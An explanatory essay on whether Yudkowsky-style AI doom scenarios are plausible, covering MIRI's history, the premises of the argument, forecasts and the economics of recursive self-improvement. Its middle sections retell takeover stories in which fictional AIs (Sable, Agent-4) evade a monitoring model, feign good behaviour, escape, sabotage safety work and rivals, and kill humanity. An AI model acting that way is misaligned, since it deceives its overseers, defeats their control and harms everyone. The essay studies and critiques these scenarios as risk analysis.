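# Are Yudkowsky-style AI doom scenarios plausible, and how do they differ from other catastrophic risks?

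## The range of AI catastrophe scenarios

Artificial intelligence (AI) could contribute to a catastrophe in several different ways. In the doom scenario, engineers build a machine far more capable than any human, its goals turn out to differ from theirs, and it takes control of the world and kills everyone. In ordinary catastrophic-risk scenarios, which don't require a hostile machine, a terrorist might design a virus with AI help, an automated weapon might start a war, or institutions might decay over decades as people hand their decisions to software. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) draws a related distinction between "decisive" catastrophes, which happen in one abrupt event, and "accumulative" ones, in which many smaller harms weaken a society until a modest shock makes it collapse.

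Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and AI researcher, is the best-known proponent of the doom scenario. He believes that building a superintelligent AI with present methods would lead to this outcome by default, and that only halting development would be an adequate response.

### Yudkowsky, MIRI and the rationalist community

People worried about machines taking control long before Yudkowsky. Kasirzadeh cites the novelist Samuel Butler in 1863, then the mathematicians Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener, and I. J. Good, who wrote about "ultraintelligent machines" in the 1960s. But she traces the discussion after 2000 to Yudkowsky's informal writings, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom later developed into a systematic case.

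Yudkowsky, born in 1979, is self-taught and never attended high school or college. In 2000 he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, originally to speed up the development of AI. He soon began to worry that the AI he hoped to build would be very hard to control, and by 2005 the institute had turned to identifying and managing the danger. It was renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. MIRI is a non-profit in Berkeley, California, and for most of its history it did technical research on how to design an AI that stays safe as it learns and changes. Transformer's *Book Review* points out the irony that the warnings about AI's power also attracted people to building it, including a young Greg Brockman, who later co-founded OpenAI.

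The rationalist community grew up around hundreds of blog posts that Yudkowsky wrote between 2006 and 2009 on probability, cognitive bias and the philosophy of science. In 2009 he founded LessWrong, which became the community's main forum. Members try to reason well about uncertain questions, usually by assigning probabilities and revising them as evidence comes in. The community overlaps heavily with effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good, and human extinction caused by AI is one of its central concerns. Some members and former members say that aspects of the community are cult-like. This may affect how much weight to give agreement among rationalists, but it doesn't show whether the argument about AI is sound.

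For years the argument circulated mostly within these groups. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which drew on Yudkowsky's work, brought it to academics and technology executives, and donations to MIRI rose. But Yudkowsky was losing hope. On April Fool's Day 2022 he announced, only ostensibly as a joke, that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity", because humanity was not going to solve the problem or even try very hard. In March 2023 he called in *Time* magazine for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large AI training runs, and said governments should enforce it with air strikes on rogue data centres if necessary. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, judges that Yudkowsky's pessimism has held steady since 2022.

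Two months later the subject reached the front pages in a much milder form. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a one-sentence statement. Its signatories declared that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside other threats to whole societies, such as pandemics and nuclear war. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists alive, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). Meta's leaders did not sign. In the preamble, which DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) reproduces in part, the organisers explained that people find it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that a succinct statement might get the discussion going.

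Signatories of the 2023 statement endorsed only a ranking of priorities. The statement gives no probability, date, remedy or account of how extinction would happen. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) cites it in support of a far stronger claim, that human extinction is "the expected outcome" if researchers build superintelligence with anything like current methods. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% could sincerely sign the 2023 statement and still reject MIRI's claim entirely. The statement is therefore good evidence that leading researchers take the risk of extinction seriously, but not that they accept Yudkowsky's reasons or share his confidence.

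Meanwhile, MIRI reported in its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) that public communication and policy had become its top priority. It had grown more pessimistic about solving the technical problem in time and relatively more hopeful that governments would agree to stop frontier AI development for a very long time. The main product of that effort is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a bestseller that Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, published in September 2025.

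### AGI, superintelligence, misalignment and takeover

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. People disagree so much about where the boundary lies that Yudkowsky and Soares avoid the term. Forecasters have tried to define it more precisely because they need something they can score. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), "powerful AI" means systems that outperform humans in at least 95% of economically relevant domains. This definition comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, where Karger is research director, and it still leaves room for argument about which domains count.

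A superintelligence is an AI that substantially surpasses humans in all intellectual capacities. In their book, Yudkowsky and Soares set the threshold at a machine smarter than all of humanity combined, and they make clear that their warning is not about any existing system. The fact that today's chatbots could not conquer the world therefore does not rebut their argument. The dispute is about future systems and how much of what researchers learn from present ones will apply to them.

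Misalignment is a difference between what an AI system pursues and what its makers intended. It ranges from mild, familiar cases, such as a chatbot that encourages a user's delusions, to the kind that worries Yudkowsky, in which a machine would treat humanity as an obstacle. Alignment researchers try to close the gap by shaping a system's goals or by finding out what they are.

An AI takeover means that AI systems gain lasting control over humanity against its will. The definition leaves open whether anyone dies.

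### Why a clever machine might do something terrible

Bostrom set out the standard form of two claims meant to explain why a truly intelligent machine might still bring about the doom scenario. Most people's first reaction is that such a machine would know better.

The orthogonality thesis is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. Bostrom illustrates it with an AI whose only aim is to make as many paperclips as possible. That goal is pointless by human standards, but if the thesis is right, more intelligence would make the AI better at producing paperclips without giving it any reason to care about anything else.

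Instrumental convergence is the claim that most goals give an agent reason to seek the same means, such as resources and self-preservation. Kasirzadeh retells an example, attributed to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, in which someone asks a very advanced AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. Because more computing power would help, the AI might appropriate the Earth's resources to build supercomputers, harming people without any malice towards them. Extra computers would also help with almost any other ambitious task, as would not being switched off before finishing.

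Orthogonality and instrumental convergence are weaker claims than they may sound. Orthogonality concerns which goals are possible, not which goals a particular training method tends to produce. Instrumental convergence implies that an AI would have a reason to seek power, but other goals or practical limits could outweigh that reason, and Kasirzadeh calls the steps in such stories only "putatively" rational. Someone can accept both claims and still think doom is unlikely. If the claims are true, though, we can't assume that intelligence brings good intentions with it. The rest of the case depends on claims about how engineers train AI, how quickly it improves, and what it could do against resistance.

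### Global catastrophe, existential catastrophe and extinction

Much of the confusion in public debate comes from treating these outcomes as the same thing.

A global catastrophe is an event with an enormous death toll. The term has no agreed definition, as the review *Extinction of the human species* notes, so forecasting studies set their own thresholds. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which brought together experts and "superforecasters" (people with strong records of prediction), defined it as the death of at least 10% of the world's population within five years, which today would be more than 800 million people. The blogger Scott Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* that the Mongol conquests and the Black Death each killed about a fifth of humanity, but over decades, and that it is unclear whether anything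 in recorded history would qualify.

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A collapse from which civilisation never recovers would count, even if some people survived. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves rejects defining the term as extinction alone, partly because humanity will end eventually anyway. This is why Bostrom's older definition refers to *premature* extinction, and it also includes the permanent destruction of humanity's potential.

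Extinction is the narrowest of these outcomes. The tournament's organisers defined it as a human population below 5,000, so a catastrophe that left a few scattered survivors would still count.

A catastrophe can fit one of these categories without fitting another. A pandemic that killed a billion people, after which societies rebuilt, would be a global catastrophe but not an existential one. A takeover that left everybody alive and fed but permanently without a say in their future would be an existential catastrophe, though a measure based on deaths would miss it. Estimates also vary greatly with the outcome chosen. Experts in the tournament put the chance of a catastrophe from any source by 2100 at 20%, and of extinction at 6%. In a later project, which Karger describes in Rodriguez and Harris's podcast episode, the institute used another category, which combined AI-caused extinction with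 cases where AI at least halves the population and greatly reduces human wellbeing. Two estimates of "AI risk" are therefore directly comparable only if they refer to the same outcome.

### Who believes what

From the least alarmed to the most, the main positions are these:

1. AI is a normal technology. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that it will spread through society gradually, as electricity did, and that people can keep control of it by fairly ordinary means.
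2. The risk is serious but manageable. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, signed the 2023 statement and continues to build advanced models, on the view that careful developers and governments can contain the danger.
3. There is a substantial risk of takeover. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the same company, said in September 2026 that AI could kill all humans and that Anthropic does not yet have a plan to align superintelligence.
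4. Extinction is nearly certain if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods, as Yudkowsky and Soares maintain.

Probability estimates don't distinguish the middle positions well. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* puts Hubinger's estimate of extinction at more than 10% within a decade and Amodei's estimate of a civilisational catastrophe at 10–25%. These are different outcomes, and Amodei's figure is hardly more optimistic. The two men seem to differ more in their confidence that somebody will find a workable plan than in their percentages. Critics are also right to question the numbers. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who rejects the doom argument, calls them gut feelings, and Hinton, who gives one himself, has said that anybody who does so is making a wild guess.

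Yudkowsky is nearly certain of catastrophe if superintelligence is built, and MIRI maintains that a sufficiently aggressive policy response could still avert it. In practice he expects little from governments, and he once gave the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose a 99.5% chance of being killed by AI.

The positions on this list do not divide neatly between rationalists and everyone else. Hinton and Bengio, who made their names in academic deep learning, are among the most prominent people warning of extinction, while many people in the rationalist and effective altruist world reject MIRI's conclusions. Part of that disagreement is about tone. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* describes "incrementalists" who believe that moderation preserves their relationships with universities, companies and governments, while MIRI believes that the public is tired of cautious messaging and might respond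 to a blunt case.

The disagreement over policy is deeper. Yudkowsky and Soares want to make it illegal to own more than eight of the most powerful AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. A single leading training run uses tens of thousands. Asterisk's *More Was Possible* reports that more mainstream safety organisations think this gives up valuable work for a policy that is impossible to implement and would wreck the world economy if implemented. The same review reports that safety advocates widely agree that a superintelligence would be able and inclined to dominate the world, but disagree more about whether it would then kill everyone.

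Some reviewers who take the danger seriously also criticize the book. Kraus considers its thesis unproven because nobody knows how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned machine would win, or what will happen before one exists, but he thinks it is equally premature for sceptics to conclude that the thesis is wrong. In *I enjoyed most of IABIED* (the book's initials), an AI safety researcher disagrees sharply with Yudkowsky and Soares about the probability of takeover, because the researcher expects many opportunities to reduce the risk before superintelligence arrives. The researcher thinks most of the effort should go into using those opportunities.

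## Yudkowsky's argument and the stories that illustrate it

Yudkowsky has made the case for doom many times, most fully in three texts. In 2022 he published *AGI Ruin*, a long list of reasons he expects advanced AI to kill everyone. He introduced it as a poorly organised list of rants, released because he had tried and failed to write a better version. MIRI later published an edited version with a short introduction. *The Problem*, which MIRI posted to LessWrong in August 2025, covers similar material more calmly and in a clearer order. Yudkowsky and Soares wrote their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, for readers with no background in the subject.

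The emphasis varies, but the case rests on six premises:

1. AI capability does not stop at the human level.
2. A superintelligence will pursue goals.
3. Present training methods will give it the wrong goals.
4. Its makers can't repeat the first critical try. The first time anyone operates an AI capable of killing everyone, its goals must already be right, because nobody will be left to correct a failure.
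5. A superintelligence with the wrong goals will kill everyone.
6. No single developer can avert this by abstaining, because others will go ahead.

Most engineering projects survive their early mistakes. Yudkowsky's premise about the first critical try is meant to explain why that would not save us from AI. Most dangerous products also have at least some responsible makers, and his premise about abstaining is meant to explain why that would not save us either.

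### The reasoning behind the premises

To argue that AI progress won't stop at human ability, MIRI points to AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go. In three days it went from knowing nothing about Go to playing better than any human, without studying human games. Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, which makes it much easier to practise than science or politics. MIRI also points out that transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and that engineers can often make an AI larger by connecting more chips, whereas the width of the birth canal limited the growth of the human brain. An AI could also help to improve its own software, which might set off an intelligence explosion, a rapid acceleration of AI progress caused by AI systems doing AI research. The core argument doesn't depend on the speed of the transition to superhuman AI, a point on which Max Harms,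 an alignment researcher at MIRI, agrees with a critic of the book.

When MIRI says an AI has goals, it means only that the AI persistently changes the world in ways that lead to a particular long-term outcome, whether or not it feels anything. Its example is Stockfish, the leading chess program, which never eases off out of mercy and finds a new plan whenever an opponent blocks the old one. MIRI's researchers think that any system able to finish long, difficult projects in a surprising world must be just as persistent. Companies that want AI to run such projects are therefore asking for goal-directed machines. Instrumental convergence would give such a machine reason to resist being switched off or given new goals.

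Stockfish also illustrates a weakness in the premise, because it relentlessly pursues victory on the board but pursues nothing beyond it. The reviewer in The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* complains that Yudkowsky and Soares barely defend their assumption that nobody could build a superintelligence that answers questions honestly and has no long-term aims of its own. The reviewer thinks most of the intelligent disagreement with them is about this assumption. Many people picture superintelligence as a much better ChatGPT, but the argument requires a system that acts on its own plans.

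In Yudkowsky's argument, an AI's goals would be wrong because engineers don't write them in directly. They run a training process that adjusts an enormous set of numbers until the system's behaviour scores well, and nobody can reliably tell from those numbers what the system is aiming at. MIRI divides the difficulty in two. Outer alignment means choosing a goal that would be safe for a superintelligence to pursue, and inner alignment means getting a chosen goal into the system. MIRI considers inner alignment the more basic problem, because it thinks developers are so far from being able to install a goal that they won't reach the point where choosing the wrong one matters.

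The main analogy is with evolution. Natural selection favoured whatever helped our ancestors to reproduce, but it gave them various other desires rather than a single-minded desire for descendants. One was a taste for sugar and fat, which was a good guide to nutrition until people invented junk food. By the same reasoning, training would give an AI goals that only approximate the intended one. Pursuing them would produce good enough results while the AI is weak, but not once it has more options.

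The argument about the first critical try starts from the fact that engineers can't train an AI by letting it kill people and then penalizing it. They have to train it while it is too weak to be dangerous, and rely on its good behaviour carrying over to situations in which it could overpower people. In the edited *AGI Ruin* that MIRI published, Yudkowsky adds a rough estimate of how many problems researchers will fail to see beforehand. He expects some AI systems to begin at some point to feign good behaviour to deceive their makers. If we know nothing else about this problem, we might guess that it appears about halfway through the sequence of alignment problems that emerge as systems improve. About half of the problems would then first appear after the AI had started hiding things. This figure rests on an assumption of ignorance, not on data. Yudkowsky accepts that researchers could provoke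 some of the later problems early in a laboratory, but he doubts that they could anticipate all the deadly ones or that their solutions would carry over.

A superintelligence could kill everyone without hating anyone. It might need the land or the oxygen for something else, produce so much waste heat that people couldn't survive, or remove humanity to prevent us from building a rival. Some object that nobody knows what such a machine would want. MIRI replies that uncertainty about the details doesn't make good outcomes as likely as bad ones, because most goals a superintelligence might have would be very bad for us, and most of the worlds it might try to create would have no room for human life. But this reply, like the orthogonality thesis, concerns only which goals are possible. If training reliably produced even a modest concern for people, it wouldn't matter how many of the possible goals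 are bad for us. The premise that a superintelligence would kill us therefore depends heavily on the premise about training.

Finally, Yudkowsky argues that one company's restraint would achieve little. The necessary chips are widespread and researchers keep publishing better methods, so he expected in 2022 that two years after the leading developer became able to destroy the world, five others would be able to do so too. To prevent this, the leader would have to use its AI for what he called a "pivotal act", something drastic enough to stop everyone else. His stock example is destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips on which companies train AI. He uses it to indicate how powerful the AI would have to be, and does not advocate doing it. He thinks any AI that powerful would be deadly if its makers had got its goals wrong. In *AGI Ruin* he briefly noted one exception, a complete worldwide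 stop to progress in both chips and software. By the time of the book, a worldwide halt had become his and Soares's main proposal.

### What Yudkowsky does not claim

Yudkowsky doesn't think alignment is impossible. If a textbook arrived from a hundred years in the future, with all the simple ideas that work in practice, he believes people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. He compares the missing ideas to a small change in the design of neural networks. For decades, most researchers used a fragile mathematical function, the sigmoid, in their artificial neurons. Eventually they found that a trivial one, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, worked much better. He suspects that alignment has similarly simple solutions and that a century of unlimited retries would be enough to find them, but he thinks we will have to succeed without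 that century of retries.

Yudkowsky also sets a very low bar for success, so his pessimism does not come from defining it too strictly. He says he would accept an AI that carried out some enormous, world-changing task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He would count alignment as solved if anyone survived at all. By that standard, even a takeover that left humanity permanently powerless would count as success.

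He also doesn't claim to know when any of this will happen. According to SuperSummary's study guide to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Soares separate "hard calls" from "easy calls", and they consider the arrival date of superintelligence a hard call and its consequences easier to predict. In *The Problem*, MIRI doesn't rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, but would be only moderately surprised if such AI were still two decades away.

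### Three stories of extinction

The nanotechnology story in *AGI Ruin* is only a few sentences long. An AI far more capable than any human has access to the internet and no reason to spare anyone. It uses commercial services and an unwitting person to obtain microscopic machines, which build better ones. These multiply, spread around the world unnoticed and strike on a timer, killing everyone within the same second. Yudkowsky gives no dates and doesn't explain where the AI came from.

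Sable's story fills the middle part of the book. In the near future, a company called Galvanic finishes training an advanced reasoning model, Sable, which can do much of its thinking in strings of numbers instead of ordinary language. Galvanic runs Sable on all of the company's chips for sixteen hours to test it on a large set of hard mathematical problems. The company is fairly careful, forbidding Sable to improve itself and using a smaller AI to watch for forbidden thoughts. But Sable drifts into a way of thinking that the smaller AI doesn't recognise, and decides to escape.

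Sable arranges for its aims to survive in the weaker model that Galvanic sells to the public. Some copies of that model escape, acquire money, computers and human helpers, and begin sabotaging rival AI projects. Sable still needs people to maintain the data centres, so instead of killing everyone it releases a virus that seems mild but later causes cancer. Desperate for cures, people give AI vast amounts of computing power and let it do the work of the sick. The pandemic comes in several waves, which deepen their dependence on AI.

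Meanwhile, Sable has not made itself as intelligent as it could, because it has an alignment problem of its own and can't be sure a smarter successor would share its goals. Eventually it solves the problem and becomes superintelligent. Once machines can do all the work it needs, it either kills the remaining people directly or expands its industry until the planet is too hot for them. The escape begins within the sixteen-hour run, but the takeover has to last through the whole pandemic, until Sable no longer needs human labour.

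The most detailed of the three stories is *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025) wrote as a dated chronicle. Daniel Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher, and Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it more engaging. The story starts in mid-2025 with AI assistants that are impressive in demonstrations but unreliable in practice. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, concentrates on AI that speeds up AI research. In February 2027 Chinese spies steal its best model. A month later OpenBrain has an AI that writes code better than any human, and by June the company is making roughly a year's worth of algorithmic progress every month.

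Agent-4 arrives in September and is better than any human at AI research. Its training mostly rewarded success at difficult tasks, and it has come to treat honesty and the company's other rules as annoying constraints. It plans to make its successor loyal to itself. An older AI and some researchers notice signs that it is sabotaging safety work, although the evidence is circumstantial. In October a whistleblower tells the press, which causes a public outcry. OpenBrain's Chinese rival is two months behind, and a joint committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4.

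AI 2027 has two endings. In the "race" ending, which follows from that vote, Agent-4 builds Agent-5, which makes itself indispensable to officials. According to AI 2027, the plot would work even if Agent-5 were only as persuasive as an ordinary corporate lobbyist. December 2027 is probably the last month in which humans could have kept control. During 2028 the American and Chinese AIs each urge their own side to arm, and by the end of the year robot factories under Agent-5's direction are producing a million new robots a month. In 2029 the two AIs negotiate a peace and hand over to a joint successor that secretly serves them both. For a while life is extremely comfortable. Then, in mid-2030, people are in the way of the successor's expanding factories, and it releases biological weapons. Most people die within hours, and drones hunt down the rest. The whole story takes about five years, and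 the part after the vote takes less than three.

If the committee slows down instead, OpenBrain returns to AI whose reasoning humans can read and eventually builds a superintelligence that obeys its overseers. Humanity survives, but a small group of company and government officials ends up with power over everyone's future, according to the summary of *AI 2027*.

### Illustration or forecast?

Yudkowsky describes the nanotechnology plan as a lower bound. A superintelligence could presumably do at least as well as a plan that one human has already thought of, so if that plan would work, humanity would lose. He can concede that the AI would probably do something else, but he can't so easily concede that the plan is infeasible, because a plan that wouldn't work doesn't set a lower bound.

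Yudkowsky and Soares offer the Sable scenario as an illustration, and they write in the book's online supplement (*Resources for Part II*) that it "isn't a prediction". Every added detail makes a story less likely to come true exactly as written. Ten independent details that are each 90% likely will all turn out right only about 35% of the time. They argue that an outcome can still be predictable when the events leading to it aren't, if nearly all paths end in that outcome.

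They also explain, under *Why did you pick this setup?*, that they set the story near the present largely because this was easier to write. The real future will contain messy, contingent details that readers would find absurd, much as someone in 1925 would have struggled with a description of social media. They therefore call their version "more plausible, and thus less realistic".

The stated goal of AI 2027, by contrast, is "predictive accuracy". It draws on trends in AI progress, about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. When it was published, its authors considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI, though their median estimates were somewhat later. They also thought the progress they describe during 2027 could plausibly go up to about five times faster or slower. Because the scenario gives dates for events, readers can check its accuracy, and people have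 already begun to. Events in the next few years can't refute the Sable story in this way, since nobody offered it as a prediction.

That protects the story from some criticism, but it also limits what the story can prove. One coherent path to extinction is evidence that extinction is possible. To show that most paths end there, Yudkowsky and Soares need the general argument in the first part of their book, which they say is meant to make the case. Mechanize's *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* criticizes them for relying too much on parables even there.

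Alexander doesn't think Sable is a good illustration either. The plot starts with an invented technique that lets Sable become much smarter simply by using more chips at once, which he sees as a *deus ex machina*. Most researchers who worry about takeover expect many competing AI systems to improve over years, whereas MIRI imagines one system turning from safe to dangerous at a particular moment, which the technique provides. He argues that if Yudkowsky and Soares think such a breakthrough is likely, they should defend that view at length, since it divides them from everybody else, and that otherwise they shouldn't have built the story on it. He also finds the escapes and secret plots needlessly dramatic, because companies are already eager to connect AI to everything. Alexander helped write AI 2027, so he isn't a neutral judge of a competing story, but his objection to the technique doesn't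 depend on which story is better told.

AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gives a related reason for changing the plot in the video retelling. AI in Context wanted Sable to resemble current AI more closely than it does in the book, where it has abilities that today's leading models lack but might plausibly have within a few years. The Argument's reviewer accepts the story's intended point, that a superintelligence could defeat us, but found the idea that a company might stumble into superintelligence overnight the weakest part of the book.

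Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the story doesn't depend on this opening, and they sketch three others. Researchers might find a better way for AI to learn or remember. AI might stall for years before somebody discovers a new algorithm. Or progress might be slow, without any breakthrough, as AI spreads through the economy and engineers patch its misbehaviour, until one ordinary day the machines become able to push humanity aside if they coordinate. Yudkowsky and Soares invite unpersuaded readers to write a detailed story in which things go well. In their experience, such stories make the AI either unrealistically easy to align or unrealistically weak.

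This answers part of Alexander's objection by showing that they don't consider a sudden jump essential, which fits Harms's remark about speed. But slow progress would give people years to study dangerous systems and react to failures. Because Sable leaps ahead unnoticed, the story doesn't have to show what people would do with that time. In AI 2027, by contrast, researchers catch the AI and the public finds out, but a committee still makes the wrong choice by a 6–4 vote. That story is more relevant to someone who doubts that people would squander their warnings, although such a close vote doesn't make the outcome look inevitable.

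### Possible, default and nearly certain

People who debate these stories often slide between three different claims.

The weakest claim is that extinction is possible. It requires only one route to extinction in which every step is possible. Anybody who thinks the danger deserves attention accepts it, and so do many people who think the danger is small.

A stronger claim is that extinction is the default outcome, by which MIRI means that it will happen if developers build superintelligence with present methods and nothing unusual intervenes. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) similarly describes the book's case as one in which loss of control is the default. A default outcome can be avoided, as when vaccination after a bite prevents death from rabies. Calling extinction the default implies that it is more likely than not without special effort, but doesn't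 specify how much more likely or how hard that effort would be.

The strongest claim is that extinction is nearly certain. In *The Problem*, MIRI reports that its research leaders would put the probability "upward of 90%" unless governments respond aggressively and soon. The book's title is about what happens if someone builds a superintelligence, but this estimate assumes only that governments don't act, so it also has to allow for the chance that nobody succeeds in building one.

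Conditions like these can greatly change the overall estimate of risk. Someone who is 95% sure that superintelligence would kill us, but thinks there is an even chance that the world will stop before anyone builds it, should put the overall risk from superintelligence at about 48%. Harms describes MIRI's position as "conditional doom, but also conditional hope", and he dislikes single estimates of doom partly because they leave out the conditions.

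Harms also argues that critics who call the book overconfident have mistaken its thesis. He says Yudkowsky and Soares are defending the claim that if anyone builds superintelligence with modern methods, everyone will die, not the claim that readers should be more than 90% sure of this. Their own confidence comes from years of looking for solutions and failing to find any, and a short introductory book can't pass that experience on. Harms thinks a non-expert who finishes the book as pessimistic as Yudkowsky and Soares has probably made a mistake. He says the book also argues that humanity may plausibly build superintelligence with something like present methods, and that we should take dramatic action to stop until we have better methods.

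The distinction is fair. A critic who shows that the book doesn't justify near-certainty hasn't shown that its central claim is false, but defenders can't cite the book as grounds for near-certainty either. That confidence rests on the private judgement of people who tried to solve the problem, which outsiders have no good way to check. And when authors state without qualification that everyone will die, readers can reasonably take this as a claim about how sure they are.

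In the review that Harms was answering, a philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog treated doom as possible but far from certain. He divided the argument into five stages at which doom might be averted. He gave a 10% chance that nobody ever builds a superintelligence, 70% that ordinary training makes it safe, 70% that better alignment methods work if ordinary training doesn't, 60% that people catch dangerous AI and shut it down in time, and 20% that AI couldn't defeat humanity anyway. The chance that all five fail is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or about 2.6%. He still considers that an insane risk to take.

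Harms replies that this method can make almost anything look improbable. Yudkowsky calls the error the multiple-stage fallacy. People tend to give every stage a moderate probability, revise their view too little after imagining that the earlier safeguards failed, and forget other routes to the same outcome, such as a human who deliberately uses a superintelligence to kill. Harms shows that multiplying probabilities can also make doom look likely. If humanity has a 99% chance of surviving superintelligence in each of the next hundred years, its chance of dying within the century is about 63%. Neither calculation settles the question by itself. The 2.6% depends most on the three middle estimates, about training, better methods and catching dangerous AI in time. Lowering each of those to 10% and leaving the other two unchanged would give 52%.

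## How quickly AI could outgrow human control

AI companies already use their models to help build the next ones. If this speeds up research, a better model arrives sooner and does a larger share of the work on its successor, which then also arrives sooner. I. J. Good described this feedback in 1965, and Yudkowsky later popularised it as "recursive self-improvement". An intelligence explosion would follow if the feedback were strong enough to make each round faster than the last.

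*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that AI agents, human staff, automated tests and data centres can together form the self-improvement loop, which people often picture as a single program rewriting its own code. It also warns that evidence of AI helping researchers does not show that the loop sustains itself.

### When the loop grows and when it fades

Every improvement helps with further research, but the next improvement is usually harder to find. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out which effect wins. They follow a gain in algorithmic efficiency, which means reaching the same ability with less computing power. (By one measure, the computing power needed to train a model as good as GPT-2 fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026.) More efficient algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research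 effort, and more research effort makes the algorithms more efficient again. Progress accelerates without outside help if

**c × e × r > 1**

Here *c* is the percentage rise in capability from a 1% rise in algorithmic efficiency, *e* is the percentage rise in research effort from 1% more capability, and *r* is the eventual percentage rise in efficiency from 1% more research effort. If the product of the three is above 1, progress keeps speeding up even if nobody adds researchers or chips. If it is exactly 1, progress continues at a steady rate, and if it is below 1, progress slows down unless people keep adding researchers and chips.

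Suppose the first doubling of efficiency takes twelve months, and each later doubling takes twice as much work as the one before. If each doubling also triples research effort, the next two take eight months and just over five months, and in theory an infinite number of doublings would fit into three years. If each doubling raises research effort by only 50%, the next two take sixteen months and about twenty-one months, and progress keeps slowing until the explosion dies out.

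Even if machines did all the research, returns could diminish so steeply that the product in the formula stays below 1. I. J. Good was therefore wrong that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, steady progress has required ever more research effort.

The product can also fall as progress continues. AI researchers have to test their ideas, and according to one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. An AI that thinks of ideas ten times faster would speed up research by much less than that if it had to test them on the same chips. Good training data might run short, or AI might remain poor at judging which directions are worth pursuing. Some gains are limited, since software that already runs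 at half its maximum efficiency can become at most twice as efficient. Others help only in very large training runs, so companies would still need more chips to benefit from them. Some work also has to happen in sequence. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* lists a report in which Phil Trammell, one of Cunningham's co-authors, argues that this could delay an explosion even after AI has automated research.

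Cunningham and colleagues therefore think "growth spurts" are likely, in which AI rapidly improves the parts of the process it is good at until some other part limits progress. They also think an explosion is more likely at first in "narrow" abilities that computers can check automatically, such as coding and mathematics. An AI that became superhuman at optimising software might still be mediocre at politics, persuasion or running a factory, and it would need more than coding ability to take over the world. But a narrow system might discover a much better way of learning, and the progress would then spread to all other abilities.

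### Why speed matters

Yudkowsky's core argument doesn't require a fast transition, but the speed largely determines how long people would have to notice a problem and respond.

Nobody has measured how much progress separates an AI that can automate AI research from one that could overpower humanity, but suppose it is five years' worth at today's pace. That progress would take 20 months at three times today's pace, 12 months at five times, and 6 months at ten times. It would take less time if the pace kept rising and more if bottlenecks set in.

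In 20 months, a determined government could pass a law, and researchers could investigate a serious failure and change how they train their models. They could do very little of this in six months. METR, a Berkeley non-profit that evaluates advanced AI, recently spent eleven weeks investigating a single company. If AI advanced ten times faster than it does today, an investigation of that length would span about two years of progress at today's pace, so the findings would describe models that were long out of date. Rodriguez similarly argues in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that each round of the loop leaves less time to safety-test a new model before it starts helping to build the next.

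The speed of progress also affects whether one AI could get far ahead of all the others. A company two months behind the leader is not far behind today, but if progress were ten times faster, those two months would equal 20 months of progress at today's pace. Faster progress therefore makes it less likely that competing AI systems could keep each other in check.

### Three expectations

Yudkowsky and his colleagues at MIRI think AI with human-level generality would probably lead to superintelligence quickly, because computers have rarely stayed at the human level for long. Their main example is Go, the kind of closed, checkable task where Cunningham and colleagues would expect the fastest progress. The psychologist Steven Pinker objects more fundamentally to treating intelligence as one quantity that can increase rapidly.

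William MacAskill, a philosopher and co-founder of effective altruism, expects something less extreme. His best guess is that once AI fully automates AI research, the world will make three to five years of progress in one year, measured at the pace when he wrote. In the example above, this would leave people 12 to 20 months. He considers such an acceleration *the* key challenge, and he gives perhaps a 10–20% chance to much larger explosions. He suspects that his more muted best guess explains much of why he is more optimistic than some other researchers who worry about takeover. If he is right, part of the disagreement about doom is about diminishing returns in software research.

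Others expect the bottlenecks to hold. They can accept that AI is useful to researchers but deny that the benefit will compound for long. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also stress that even a working technology spreads slowly. Many of the AI experts and superforecasters METR surveyed in August 2025 doubted that the growth of "effective compute" (computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) would triple by 2029. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. Politics may also slow progress. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

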